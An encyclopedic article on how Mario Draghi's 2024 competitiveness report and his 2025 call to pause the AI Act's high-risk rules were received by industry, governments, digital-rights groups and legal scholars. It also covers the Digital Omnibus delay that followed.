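# Reception and criticism of Mario Draghi's case against EU AI regulation

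## What Draghi said about Europe's AI rules

Mario Draghi is an Italian economist who headed the European Central Bank from 2011 to 2019 and the Italian government from 2021 to 2022. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission (the EU's executive), asked him to report on how Europe could stay competitive. The Commission's web page on the project, *The future of European competitiveness*, describes the report as his "personal vision". Published on 9 September 2024, the report said, among other things, that EU technology law, including the AI Act, makes it harder for European firms to innovate. A year later Draghi asked for a pause on part of that Act. Companies, governments, campaigners and scholars have since argued over whether rules explain why Europe trails the United States and China in AI, and over what people lose when legal protections are delayed or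 weakened.

### The AI Act in outline

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The European Commission, on its page *AI Act*, calls it the first legal framework on AI anywhere. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk systems are those used in areas the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, health or critical infrastructure. Before these systems go on sale, their makers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and show that they comply. For chatbots and some other systems, the Act requires only that users can tell they are dealing with a machine. It adds no duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

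A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot. All developers of these models must provide some documentation. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations (ten trillion trillion) is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Draghi chose this compute threshold as his example.

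The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most high-risk duties were to follow in August 2026, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, in August 2027. No company had to comply with any of these rules when Draghi published his report.

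### The argument of the 2024 report

Draghi makes the core of his case in one long paragraph on page 26 of Part A, the shorter of the two volumes of his report, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). There he discusses why young technology companies in Europe fail to become large, and argues that regulation holds them back in several ways.

Registering intellectual property involves a different and costly procedure in each country, so many inventors do not do it. In the passage that critics and supporters quote most, Draghi writes that the EU "now has around 100 tech-focused laws" and that over 270 regulators are active in digital networks across the member states. He describes many of the laws as precautionary, "dictating specific business practices ex ante to avert potential risks ex post". Ex ante rules set duties before a product is in use, while ex post enforcement acts on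 harms or risks already shown. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, draws the same contrast in a policy brief between the EU, which tries to prevent irreversible harm before it emerges, and the United States, where regulators tend to wait for evidence of harm. Draghi's only example of a precautionary rule is the AI Act's compute threshold, which he says some state-of-the-art models already exceed.

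Draghi also criticizes gold-plating, the requirements that national governments add to an EU law when they apply it. He argues that gold-plating, differing rules and multiplying agencies together deter digital companies from opening subsidiaries across the Union. Limits on storing and processing data raise compliance costs and make it harder to build the large, integrated data sets that AI training needs. American firms build such data sets privately, and China can gather data through central institutions. Competition enforcement may discourage companies in the same industry from working together, and cloud providers pay repeatedly because national procurement rules differ. Draghi concludes that only larger companies, often non-European, have the money and the incentive to comply, and that young firms may decide not to operate in the EU at all.

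The reasoning is about fixed costs. A legal department that can interpret the AI Act costs a start-up nearly as much as it costs a giant, which can spread the expense over far more revenue. This general point is hard to dispute, but the compute threshold is an odd example of it. The threshold does apply before anyone has shown harm, but only to developers who can pay for enormous training runs, and on the next page Draghi doubts that smaller European companies can keep up in that race. A start-up that builds a hiring tool would have been a better example of the burden on small firms. Much of the paragraph also concerns differences between countries rather than the strictness of EU law. More uniform European rules would help with patent procedures, gold-plating and procurement, and a company could want those problems fixed and the AI Act left as it is.

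Part B of the European Union's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), the volume of detailed analysis, is gentler in tone. In it, Draghi calls the ambitions of the AI Act and of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, "commendable", but he objects that the two laws are complex and may overlap or contradict each other, and that member states enforce the GDPR differently. Companies unsure what the law requires may miss early AI innovations, and researchers carry a heavier burden. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2025), looking back at the report, cited these unclear overlaps as its example of excessive regulatory burden.

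In the same passage, Draghi writes that Europe faces "an unavoidable trade-off" between lighter rules that favour investment and stronger advance safeguards for fundamental rights and product safety. Yet he wants the lighter rules "without lowering consumer standards". If the trade-off is unavoidable, someone must give something up, and he does not say who. He recommends simpler rules, uniform application of the GDPR, the removal of overlaps with the AI Act, and sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's eye. People who want the Act simplified and people who want it cut back can both find support in this passage.

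### Where the two counts come from

The figures of 100 laws and 270 regulators appear in the same sentence but have different origins. For the number of laws, an endnote cites a factsheet by Bruegel (2024), a table of EU digital legislation that its researchers last updated in June 2024. According to Bruegel's *A dataset on EU legislation for the digital world* (2024), the table covers 12 policy fields, including cybersecurity, competition, media and finance, and separates enacted measures from those still in the legislative process and those that the Commission has only announced.

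Bruegel gives no total there, so the figure of "around 100" looks like a count of entries made for the report. It is unclear from the endnote whether the count includes pending and planned measures. If it does, the claim that the EU "now has" these laws is too strong. The factsheet lists the Platform Work Directive, for instance, under the number of its legislative procedure, and an initiative called GreenData4all with no number. Some entries are not burdens in any ordinary sense. One set up the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital projects. Others, the Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations, exempt certain agreements between competitors from the EU's ban on cartels. The number gives a fair impression of how busy EU lawmakers have been, but it is a poor measure of what a company must do. The same caution applies to the table's successor, *A dataset of EU legal and policy instruments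 for the digital world* (Zenner, Marcus and Sekut, 2025), published by the think tank CEPS, because it also lists enacted laws, active proposals and expected initiatives together.

The figure of 270 regulators cannot come from Bruegel, whose dataset lists only EU-level bodies. It comes from Cullen International, a firm that analyses regulation for corporate clients. The firm's *Draghi competitiveness report* (2024) identifies the figure as its own research on agencies that oversee digital networks across the member states, and includes it in a discussion of how national regulation multiplies the obligations of telecoms and digital operators. The average is ten agencies for each of the 27 countries. A start-up that sells only in Portugal deals with the Portuguese agencies, but a company that wants to grow across the whole Union may deal with many more, which is the problem Draghi has in mind.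 The figure is not a count of authorities that enforce the AI Act, and it is a better measure of fragmentation than of strictness.

### How much of the report this is

The AI Act is a small part of Draghi's report, whose two volumes run to nearly 400 pages and also cover energy, raw materials, defence, medicines, transport, skills and much else. The French think tank Institut Montaigne extracted 567 recommendations from 20 policy areas of Part B for *Implementing the Draghi Report*, its study of how far the EU has followed the advice.

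Draghi's *The future of European competitiveness* traces the root of Europe's weakness in digital technology to "a static industrial structure", not to regulation. In this structure, low investment and low innovation form a vicious circle. Carmakers have been Europe's biggest spenders on research for twenty years, while in the United States the top places passed from car and drug companies to software and then to digital firms. European research money therefore goes into mature technologies, where breakthroughs are rare. Few new industries emerge, so investors see little reason to put their money elsewhere. The report later includes regulatory hurdles among several weaknesses that keep challengers from breaking the circle, along with poor commercial use of university research, public funding that neglects risky projects, a divided single market and a shortage of computing power. The German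 technology news site heise read the report this way at the time. Its summary, *Draghi competition report*, led with money, skills and access to a large home market, and came to the GDPR and the AI Act near the end.

Still, Draghi gives his criticism of the rules a prominent place in the foreword, which is probably the part most politicians have read. He writes that Europe claims to favour innovation but keeps adding burdens that are "self-defeating for those in the digital sectors". He also says that inconsistent and restrictive regulations hinder innovative companies "at every stage" when they try to grow.

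His proposals in Part A were milder than that language. He wanted the EU to assess how digital and other rules affect small companies, so that it could exempt them from rules that only large ones can follow. He also wanted it to open up and harmonise national AI sandboxes for companies that join a common plan for AI in industry. Neither proposal would postpone the AI Act.

Draghi's sharpest words came at the press conference. Table.Media's *Draghi on EU digital policy* (2024) quotes him in its headline as saying "We are killing our small businesses". The quote refers only to small businesses, so retellings in which he speaks of killing Europe's companies in general overstate it. It also does not mention the AI Act. Headlines often compress, so the fuller quotation in the article is a safer guide. Asked where investment in digital technology and AI should come from, Draghi complained that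 the EU lacked focus. He said it proclaims innovation to be at the heart of what it does and then does "everything we can to keep it at a low level".

### The speech of September 2025

Draghi became much more specific on 16 September 2025, at a Brussels event marking the report's first anniversary. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) named regulation as the second of three areas of technology policy that needed more ambition. The first was removing barriers to growth, above all through a single legal regime that would let innovative firms operate in all 27 EU countries, and the third was using AI in industry.

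Draghi began with the GDPR rather than the AI Act. He said companies wanted a "radical simplification" of both the law and the national additions to it. Training AI requires vast amounts of public web data, he argued, and uncertainty about whether firms may lawfully use it causes costly delays. He also cited research that the GDPR had made data more expensive for European firms.

Draghi called the AI Act "another source of uncertainty". He said the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications". Most major developers had signed codes of practice, and these, together with guidelines the Commission issued in August 2025, had "clarified responsibilities". He objected to the next stage, which covers high-risk systems in areas like critical infrastructure and health. He argued that this stage had to be proportionate and support innovation, and that the EU should pause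 it "until we better understand the drawbacks". More broadly, he said enforcement should work through "ex post assessment", with authorities judging a model by its "real-world capabilities" and by risks it has already shown.

Draghi did not ask the EU to repeal any part of the Act, including its bans and the duties it places on developers of general-purpose models. His focus had also changed. In 2024 his only example of harmful precaution came from the rules for general-purpose models. By 2025 those rules applied, and he credited the codes and guidelines with making things clearer. His remark about real-world capabilities may continue the earlier complaint, since a compute threshold is based on the size of a model's training run rather than on what the model can do, but he did not make that connection himself.

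Draghi set a condition for ending the pause but no date, and it is not obvious how anyone would learn the drawbacks of rules that no company has yet had to follow. Estimates, pilot projects and sandboxes could provide some evidence, but he did not say what evidence would be enough. His remark on ex post enforcement also goes further than the pause. The high-risk rules require a company to show that its system complies before selling it. If authorities stepped in only after someone had demonstrated a risk, the Act would remain law, but this part of it would work on a different principle. It is unclear whether Draghi meant that much, because he gave the idea a single sentence.

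The high-risk duties were then eleven months away. The Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025, according to Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments to EU digital law, made the delay binding in July 2026.

### Statements in 2026

With the delay in place, Draghi's public argument about AI turned to computing capacity and money. In September 2026 he wrote an article for the Financial Times, and Forbes Italia's *L’Europa può avere l’AI senza oligarchi* (2026) took its headline from his message that Europe can have AI without oligarchs. According to *Draghi*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, he called the general adoption of AI perhaps the most promising route to European growth. He cited European Central Bank scenarios in which rapid adoption adds 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity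 growth. He also repeated that Europe must bring down barriers inside its own market.

The official obstacles that Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports from the article differ in kind from those of 2025. Draghi wrote that a data centre takes 42 months to build in Germany, against 24 in the United States, because of permits and grid connections. The EU hosts less than 5 percent of the world's computing capacity for AI, while the United States hosts 75 percent. He conceded that European laboratories cannot match American and Chinese ones financially, and argued that Europe should instead keep control of its data, which requires large data centres on its own soil. He wrote that Europe can require these centres to run on clean energy and recover their waste heat, and that they should pay a fair share of the costs they impose on the grid. Builders would know these duties in advance, so he accepts some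 rules set beforehand even though he prefers ex post enforcement of the AI Act.

The 2025 speech remains his most detailed known statement on the AI Act. At ETH Zurich on 1 October 2026, he instead asked the EU to invest €100 billion in AI, as AostaCronaca's *Draghi* (2026) reported.

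## Support from industry and governments, and the delay that followed

Companies were asking the EU to postpone the AI Act before Draghi did. In June 2025, dozens of start-ups and investors, including the AI video company Synthesia and the scooter company Voi, called for a pause in an open letter. A month later, the heads of some of Europe's largest firms asked for a two-year pause. Nugent (2025), in *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*, described Draghi's September speech as adding to this existing campaign. The campaign's slogan, "stop the clock", referred to postponing the dates on which parts of the Act begin to apply.

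### The case for more time

The campaign's best argument was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets out the high-risk duties in general terms, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, must turn them into specific procedures. A company that follows the resulting standards does not have to prove separately that it meets each legal requirement. Without the standards, a company preparing for August 2026 had to guess what would count as adequate risk management, and it might have to redo the work once they appeared. *Digitální omnibus* (2025), from the Czech industry confederation Svaz průmyslu, called this costly implementation "naslepo", or blindly. *AI omnibus* (2026), from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, added that official guidance was still pending and that several countries had not finished setting up their enforcement authorities. It argued that compliance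 was "not realistically possible" without these things.

Someone who approves of every high-risk duty in the Act could still accept this argument, and agree that companies should be able to find out how to meet those duties before they apply. Late standards also add to the fixed costs that burden small firms most, since a company may have to pay twice for the same legal interpretation.

Overlapping laws add to the burden. A maker of medical devices or machinery already has to pass a safety assessment under another EU law, and the AI Act requires an assessment too. Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson made a more general complaint to the EU committee of Sweden's parliament in June 2025. He said that each paragraph of EU law often has a good intention behind it, but that the paragraphs together can become almost impossible to follow. His example of confusing regulation was the AI Act, which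 was to take effect without common standards. He feared that new products would not reach the European market.

The standards are late, which justifies waiting for them but is not evidence that the duties are excessive. Many who asked for more time also wanted lighter duties.

### Who asked for what

Draghi's request covered only the high-risk stage, as Markeviciute (2025) observed in *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech*. DIGITALEUROPE and Svaz průmyslu also focused on high-risk systems when they argued for delay.

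In July 2025, about 50 business leaders, including some from Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips, asked for a broader delay, a two-year "clock-stop" that would cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) quotes their letter. The rules for general-purpose models were then a month away, and the code of practice meant to explain them, due in early May, had not appeared. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at the firm, pointed out that the signatories did not question the need for AI rules and were worried about legal certainty. By September the code existed and most major developers had signed it, so the signatories' case for delaying the general-purpose rules was much weaker.

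American technology companies and their associations continued to press for changes to the AI Act. KFGO, a US radio station, reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had called for a pause before the June summit of EU leaders. In November, according to Euronews (2025), CCIA welcomed the Commission's proposed delay but complained that the Commission had not raised the "outdated" compute threshold. Meta (2025) went furthest, asking the EU in its October submission to the Commission to pause the entire Act and remove the rules for general-purpose models. The submission cited Draghi in its second sentence, although he had asked for neither measure.

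Meta's technical objection to the threshold is worth considering. Developers cannot measure training computation precisely, and the EU's own guidelines allow a 30 percent margin of error. Meta also argued that efficient models such as the Chinese DeepSeek R1 could approach the reasoning performance of leading systems at a fraction of the training cost. If so, computation is a poor guide to what a model can do. That is a reason to find a better test, perhaps one that measures capabilities directly, but it weakens the case for CCIA's request. If capable models need less computation than before, a higher threshold would miss more of them.

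Other supporters praised the 2024 report without taking a position on the AI Act. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) called the analysis sound in *Europe's competitiveness*. It wanted less red tape and fewer reporting obligations, but its list of requests began with extra funding for research and venture capital, and it asked the EU to double the budget of its research programme for 2028 to 2034. The American software association SIIA read the report as a lesson for Washington about regulation. SIIA's *The Draghi Report* quotes Draghi at length on how carmakers have dominated European research spending for two decades, and offers this as proof that he blames the regulatory environment. The passage, however, is about industrial structure and does not mention regulation.

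### Critics who wanted more than a pause

Some critics thought Draghi had been too timid. Two early ones were Guinea and Sharma, economists at ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade. In *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness*, Guinea and Sharma (2025) wrote that he had noted both overregulation and the weakness of Europe's digital sector but had "missed the connection between these two topics". This is too harsh, since his much-quoted paragraph argues that rules stop young technology firms from growing. He does treat regulation as one cause among several, but their own position is closer to his than their criticism implies. They also blame low investment, and only one of their five recommendations is about the quality of digital rules, while the others concern trade, research spending, infrastructure and access to capital.

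After the September speech, their colleague Fredrik Erixon considered the pause itself in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*. He thought it reasonable to argue that companies do not yet understand what the Act requires of them, and that a pause might persuade investors that Europe wants their business. But he doubted that one or two years would be enough for either purpose. Delay also leaves a law's faults in place, so he preferred to cancel the Act and write a better one. He cited Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author and a former Commission official, who now wants to halt its implementation, mainly because of the late additions on general-purpose models. Erixon thought the problems went deeper and wanted all the laws that affect AI and data to be reviewed together. He admitted to a "hunch" that changing the AI Act alone would have little economic effect.

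The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objected to Draghi's whole approach. Its article *Europe’s Competitiveness Crisis Requires More Than Technocratic Tinkering* argues that he wants growth to preserve Europe's social model, but that Europe must choose between a large safety net and a competitive business environment, and between precaution and innovation. The article does not discuss the AI Act. It ends by calling for a "national developmentalist agenda" that embraces creative destruction, so its argument is not purely free-market. ITIF also disagrees with Draghi on investment, because it considers Europe's attempt to catch up in cloud computing and similar fields a waste of money better spent on biotechnology or robotics.

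ITIF's later work on the Act complicates the argument that the compute threshold harms European start-ups. In *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argued that the Act's costs fall mainly on American firms, because they supply most of the general-purpose models and many of the high-risk systems used in Europe. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the threshold, seven are American and one is European. Nagrath thinks this is unfair to the United States, but it also means that the threshold, Draghi's only example of harmful precaution in 2024, directly burdens a single European developer.

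### Governments on rules and on money

Sweden's support for delay is the best documented. Kristersson's office confirmed to Privacy Daily that he would raise a pause at the June summit, which made him the first head of government to call for one (*Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*, 2025). In July he wrote to von der Leyen asking for a grace period, according to MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025). Pinsent Masons reported that Poland's government had already given other EU ministers a paper that included the option of a "stop the clock" law for the AI Act, modelled on the one the EU used for corporate sustainability rules. According to Svaz průmyslu, a fundamental demand of the Czech Republic is that the high-risk duties not apply until the standards are ready.

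The evidence for Denmark and Germany is weaker. Erixon writes that the Danish government called for a pause as it took over the EU's rotating presidency in mid-2025. The evidence for Germany is Meta's submission, which lists it among the governments that had "raised the need to simplify" the AI rules. But simplifying the rules is not the same as delaying them, and Meta had an interest in making the list long.

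Governments disagreed about Draghi's request for money. His 2024 report called for about €800 billion a year in extra investment, some of it financed by common European debt. Howard Davies, a former British financial regulator, wrote in Social Europe's *Why the Draghi Report on EU markets matters* that the investment proposal delighted the Italians and won guarded approval from the French, while the Germans protested loudly. By 2026 common borrowing had stalled. Institut Montaigne lists Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and the Nordic countries as the main opponents of such borrowing, and France, Italy, Spain and Poland as the main advocates. Sweden and Denmark thus wanted relief from the AI Act but opposed joint debt, while Poland favoured both.

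Part of the explanation is that postponing a duty costs a finance ministry nothing. *The Draghi report, two years on* (Díez Catalán, 2026), an analysis for Spain's central bank, found that 92 percent of Draghi's proposals on regulatory simplification need no new public investment. Cost does not fully explain the pace, though, because more than half of all his proposals need no new public investment, and many of those have also moved slowly. Defence advanced quickly despite strong initial resistance, and Díez Catalán attributes this speed to a shared sense of urgency about American protection.

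How much of the 2024 agenda the EU has carried out depends on who is counting:

- Institut Montaigne put the figure at 30 percent on 1 May 2026. It compared each recommendation with the measures taken since publication, gave more weight to those that are legally harder to achieve, and gave partial credit for proposals still under negotiation. Such proposals account for 8 of the 30 points. A new fund counts as complete however little money it contains.
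- The Joint European Disruptive Initiative, which says it scores only execution, arrived at 26 percent in September 2026. It found that the EU had fully carried out none of 30 key policies, as Vasques (2026) reported in *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows*.
- The European Policy Innovation Council counted 11.2 percent complete and 20.1 percent partly done in September 2025, according to Eunews (2025). By July 2026, Díez Catalán writes, its figures for sectoral measures were 16 and 26 percent.

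These figures give context for the AI Act delay, though they do not measure economic results. Draghi did not recommend the delay in 2024. He asked for it in a single sentence a year later, and it became law less than eleven months after that.

### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Its AI part would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the Commission's confirmation that standards or other compliance tools were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. *AI omnibus*, on the Czech legal site epravo.cz, explains that the duties would have applied six or twelve months after that confirmation, depending on the type of system. This was close to what industry had asked for, and the industry association Svaz průmyslu celebrated it as a Czech success.

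Other governments were less pleased. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties* that even supporters of a pause worried about unclear criteria and unpredictable dates. Companies would have had to plan around a decision that the Commission could take at almost any time. Two European Parliament committees voted 101 to 9 for fixed dates instead, according to the Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, the member states gave final approval on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have applied.

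| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one working sandbox in each member state | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

With fixed dates, companies know when the duties begin, but they have no guarantee that the standards will be ready by then. Svaz průmyslu had welcomed a link between the start of the duties and the readiness of the standards, which the fixed dates removed. Vera Lúcia Raposo warns in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that a provider who could not comply because a standard was missing may still lack it when the new deadline comes. There is also a shortage of bodies qualified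 to certify products under several laws at once.

The Omnibus also made some substantive changes. It lets one body carry out the AI assessment together with a product's existing safety assessment, creates an EU-level sandbox with priority for smaller firms, and bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concludes that the package neither suspends the Act nor amounts to wholesale deregulation, though civil-society groups that opposed it disagree.

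### Draghi's part in the delay

Lawfare, an American legal publication, wrote that the Commission changed course "following Draghi's prompt", but the order of events only partly supports this. *European Commission Hints at Delaying the AI Act* (2025), published on the law blog Inside Global Tech, reported in June 2025, three months before the speech, that EU lawmakers were considering a delay. By early July, according to a Politico report cited by Pinsent Masons, the Commission planned to decide by the end of August whether to postpone the high-risk rules, depending on the progress of the standards. Six days after Draghi spoke, the Commission official Yvo Volman told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table, Euronews (2025) reported. This wording left room for a partial delay, which the Commission proposed two months later.

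The scope of the delay matches Draghi's request, but the reasons differ. He wanted time to learn the drawbacks of the rules. Euronews reported that the Commission cited slow implementation by member states and companies' need for time to adapt. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists late standards, unclear governance and higher compliance costs than expected. These reasons are closer to what Kristersson and the executives had said.

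American pressure also contributed to the proposed delay. *EU proposal to delay parts of its AI Act* (Heesen and Ekstrand, 2025) attributes the proposal to lobbying by technology companies and the Trump administration. *Europe Tech Regulation*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, describes the influence of both Draghi's economic warning and Trump's tariffs and attacks on European technology rules. It adds that von der Leyen wanted to avoid appearing to give in to Washington. If so, she could far more comfortably cite a report by a former head of the European Central Bank, which may be why Draghi's name comes up so often in accounts of the Omnibus.

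Draghi's 2024 report probably had more influence than his speech. It shaped the Commission's economic programme of January 2025, and Bruegel describes the Omnibus as a response to calls for faster productivity growth through lower compliance costs. Draghi did much to make that argument respectable in Brussels, but the idea of postponing the high-risk rules came from others.

### A law that can adapt

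Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, replied to Draghi two weeks before the Commission published its proposal. In *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), he accepts the worry about the Act's drawbacks but argues that a pause exposes flaws in a law's design without repairing them. The Act began as a law about uses of AI, and when ChatGPT arrived, lawmakers had to add a second layer of rules for general-purpose models. Schrepel expects technology to upset the design again. Yet nobody continuously monitors the Act's effects, reviews take place once a year, and the Commission controls technical amendments, which are slow.

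He would build the monitoring into the law. Companies would report machine-readable data, authorities would track outcomes, and the Act would set thresholds in advance, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small firms. Crossing one would trigger a revision. Draghi's condition lacked a way to identify the drawbacks and a point at which someone must act on them, and this proposal supplies both. A revision could loosen or tighten the rules, since a run of serious incidents might justify stricter ones.

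Schrepel's proposal is brief and leaves hard questions open. Companies that report their own compliance costs have a reason to exaggerate them, and lawmakers who disagree about the Act today would also disagree about where to set the thresholds. Frequent revision could create the uncertainty that companies complain about. The main high-risk rules also don't apply until December 2027, so until then, data on their compliance costs and the harms they prevent can come only from sandboxes and from companies that comply early.

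## Objections from digital-rights groups, AI safety advocates and legal scholars

Most of the groups that opposed delaying the AI Act were responding to the Commission's simplification programme and the companies that lobbied for it, not to Draghi, and some wrote before he asked for a pause. The sharpest criticism of him by name came from the legal scholars Felix Bieker and Katherine Nolan. AI safety advocates, who worry mainly about the most powerful models, hardly replied to him, although two of his remarks bear directly on their work.

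### Friction and enforcement

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, set out its position on 9 September 2025, a week before Draghi's speech. Draghi treats compliance costs as a loss that lawmakers should minimise. EDRi's *Deregulating digital rights* (2025) disputes that general view without mentioning him, arguing that regulatory "friction" can stop companies from pursuing profit, or governments from pursuing savings, regardless of the harm. Checking a hiring tool for bias before selling it takes a company time, but skipping the check leaves rejected applicants to bear the consequences of the tool's errors.

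This argument defends some duties well, but it does not cover a company that has to file the same information with two authorities in two formats, which also creates friction and protects nobody. EDRi concedes little on this point, saying that companies have persuaded the Commission to see overlap in what is really a "sophisticated tapestry" of complementary laws. That is hard to square with Draghi's examples of gold-plating. Access Now, another digital-rights organisation that does not mention him, is more accommodating. According to its *One year on, the new European Commission is abandoning human rights*, cutting burdensome red tape would not necessarily be bad if protections stayed intact, but the Commission is stripping them out.

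EDRi also thinks the Commission is working on the wrong problem. Many of the digital laws are new, and EDRi wants officials to focus on applying and enforcing them. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) made a similar point about privacy in its response to a Commission consultation. In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), Liberties asks for stronger enforcement of data protection law and better coordination between national authorities. Draghi had also complained that member states enforce the GDPR differently, so he and the campaigners are closer on this point than their tone suggests. Consistent interpretation would make it easier for start-ups to expand and for citizens to file complaints.

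ITIF responded to Draghi by name and drew the opposite lesson from his report. The AI Act gives small firms some relief, such as lighter documentation and lower fines. *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (ITIF, 2024) argues that if a rule is too onerous for small businesses, the EU should drop it for large ones as well. That does not follow, because the same duty can be excessive for a small firm but reasonable for a large one, which bears fixed costs more easily and whose mistakes reach more people.

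### Who pays for a delay

In July 2025 more than 50 organisations, including Access Now, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and the European consumer organisation BEUC, warned the Commission against reopening or delaying the Act. Their letter, quoted by Kroet and Genovese in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, rejected deregulation "in the absence of credible evidence that this would be necessary or effective". The signatories were responding to the business campaign for a pause, which Draghi joined two months later.

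The letter puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to change the law, while Draghi's pause would put it on those who want to keep the high-risk duties. Neither side had evidence from practice, but Parliament and the member states had already debated and passed the duties, which is a reason to side with the letter. The missing technical standards justified a limited delay, but not the open-ended one Draghi proposed.

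Liberties objected that any delay would "penalize providers committed to upholding fundamental rights". A firm that hired specialists and tested its products to meet the August 2026 deadline had already paid for compliance, while its slower competitors got sixteen more months without that expense. Companies may also learn to wait and lobby when the next deadline approaches. Supporters of the delay can answer that early movers keep their head start, and that without standards some of their preparation might have been wasted even if the deadline had held. Liberties gives no figures for how many firms were ready, so it is hard to say how unfair the delay was.

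Liberties also holds industry mainly responsible for the late standards, because company representatives have so much influence over the process. It cites reports on corporate influence by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. However, influence over a standard's content does not prove that companies delayed it, and small companies with no seat on the committees are hardly to blame.

The most serious objection to a pause comes from Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights*, an article about the Omnibus that does not mention Draghi. It points out that under the Act's "grandfathering" clause, high-risk systems introduced before the deadline stay exempt from many duties after it passes. Postponing the deadline would therefore exempt more systems. If an employer buys a tool for screening job applications in November 2027, someone it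 rejects in 2030 may still lack the safeguards that the Act requires of newer products.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a system loses the exemption if its maker significantly changes its design, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The 2030 deadline matters because many of Amnesty's examples involve governments, such as welfare fraud detection that disproportionately affected minorities and people on low incomes in Denmark, France, Sweden and the Netherlands. Even so, a temporary delay can have lasting effects on people who deal with private companies, and a pause without an end date would have exempted even more products. Lawmakers could have avoided this by giving every exempt system a compliance deadline.

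A company may decide that its product is not high-risk even though it is used in a listed area, but it must register and explain that decision in a public database. The Commission proposed abolishing the registration. Access Now objected that companies could then exempt themselves "without trace or accountability". Registration is a small burden compared with the high-risk duties, and without it outsiders have no easy way to find and challenge a doubtful exemption. According to Amnesty, Parliament later voted to keep the requirement in a weaker form.

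Some of what the campaigners feared did not happen. Liberties had urged the Commission to keep the fundamental rights impact assessment, which requires certain organisations to examine how a high-risk system could affect people before they use it, and the assessment was kept. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for comments on a template for the assessment in November 2026. The duty does not apply until December 2027.

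Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who invokes Draghi and thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complained on Verfassungsblog that the changes in the AI law the EU finally adopted were "more cosmetic than real". Amnesty had called the earlier proposals, which also covered the GDPR, an unprecedented rollback of online rights.

### Bieker and Nolan's reading of the speech

Bieker and Nolan made two criticisms of Draghi's speech in January 2026. Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) argues that fear of missing out on AI has led the Commission to treat protections for individuals as obstacles.

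Draghi wanted to understand the "drawbacks" before the high-risk stage went ahead. Bieker and Nolan say he meant the drawbacks of regulation, not the known problems of using AI in sensitive areas such as health. His wording supports their reading, because he used the term while asking for rules that support innovation and did not mention the harms those rules exist to prevent, or what might happen to patients and job applicants in the meantime. An inquiry that counts the drawbacks of a safety rule but not the accidents it prevents will always make the rule look too burdensome. However, Bieker and Nolan overstate the scope of his request when they describe it as a pause on the application of the AI Act.

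Bieker and Nolan's other charge is much weaker. They write that Draghi denounced procedures linked to the rule of law, which were delaying the deregulatory agenda, as complacency. Draghi said that "sometimes inertia is even presented as respect for the rule of law", and that he considered this complacency. He was criticising the use of the rule of law as an excuse for slowness. He made the remark before mentioning AI or regulation, while introducing a speech that also covers energy, defence and public investment. Bieker and Nolan use the word "consequently" to connect it to his demands on the GDPR and the AI Act, but he did not make that connection.

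Critics also quote Draghi's appeal to break taboos and refuse "self-imposed limits" as if it were about deregulation, but it follows a passage on common debt and closer integration, which are the taboos he most plausibly had in mind. Lawyers still have some reason to worry, because right after his remark on inertia Draghi said that American and Chinese competitors are "far less constrained, even when acting within the law", and he did not say which European constraints are worth keeping. Near the end he asked for "concrete dates and deliverables", but the pause he called for did not meet that standard.

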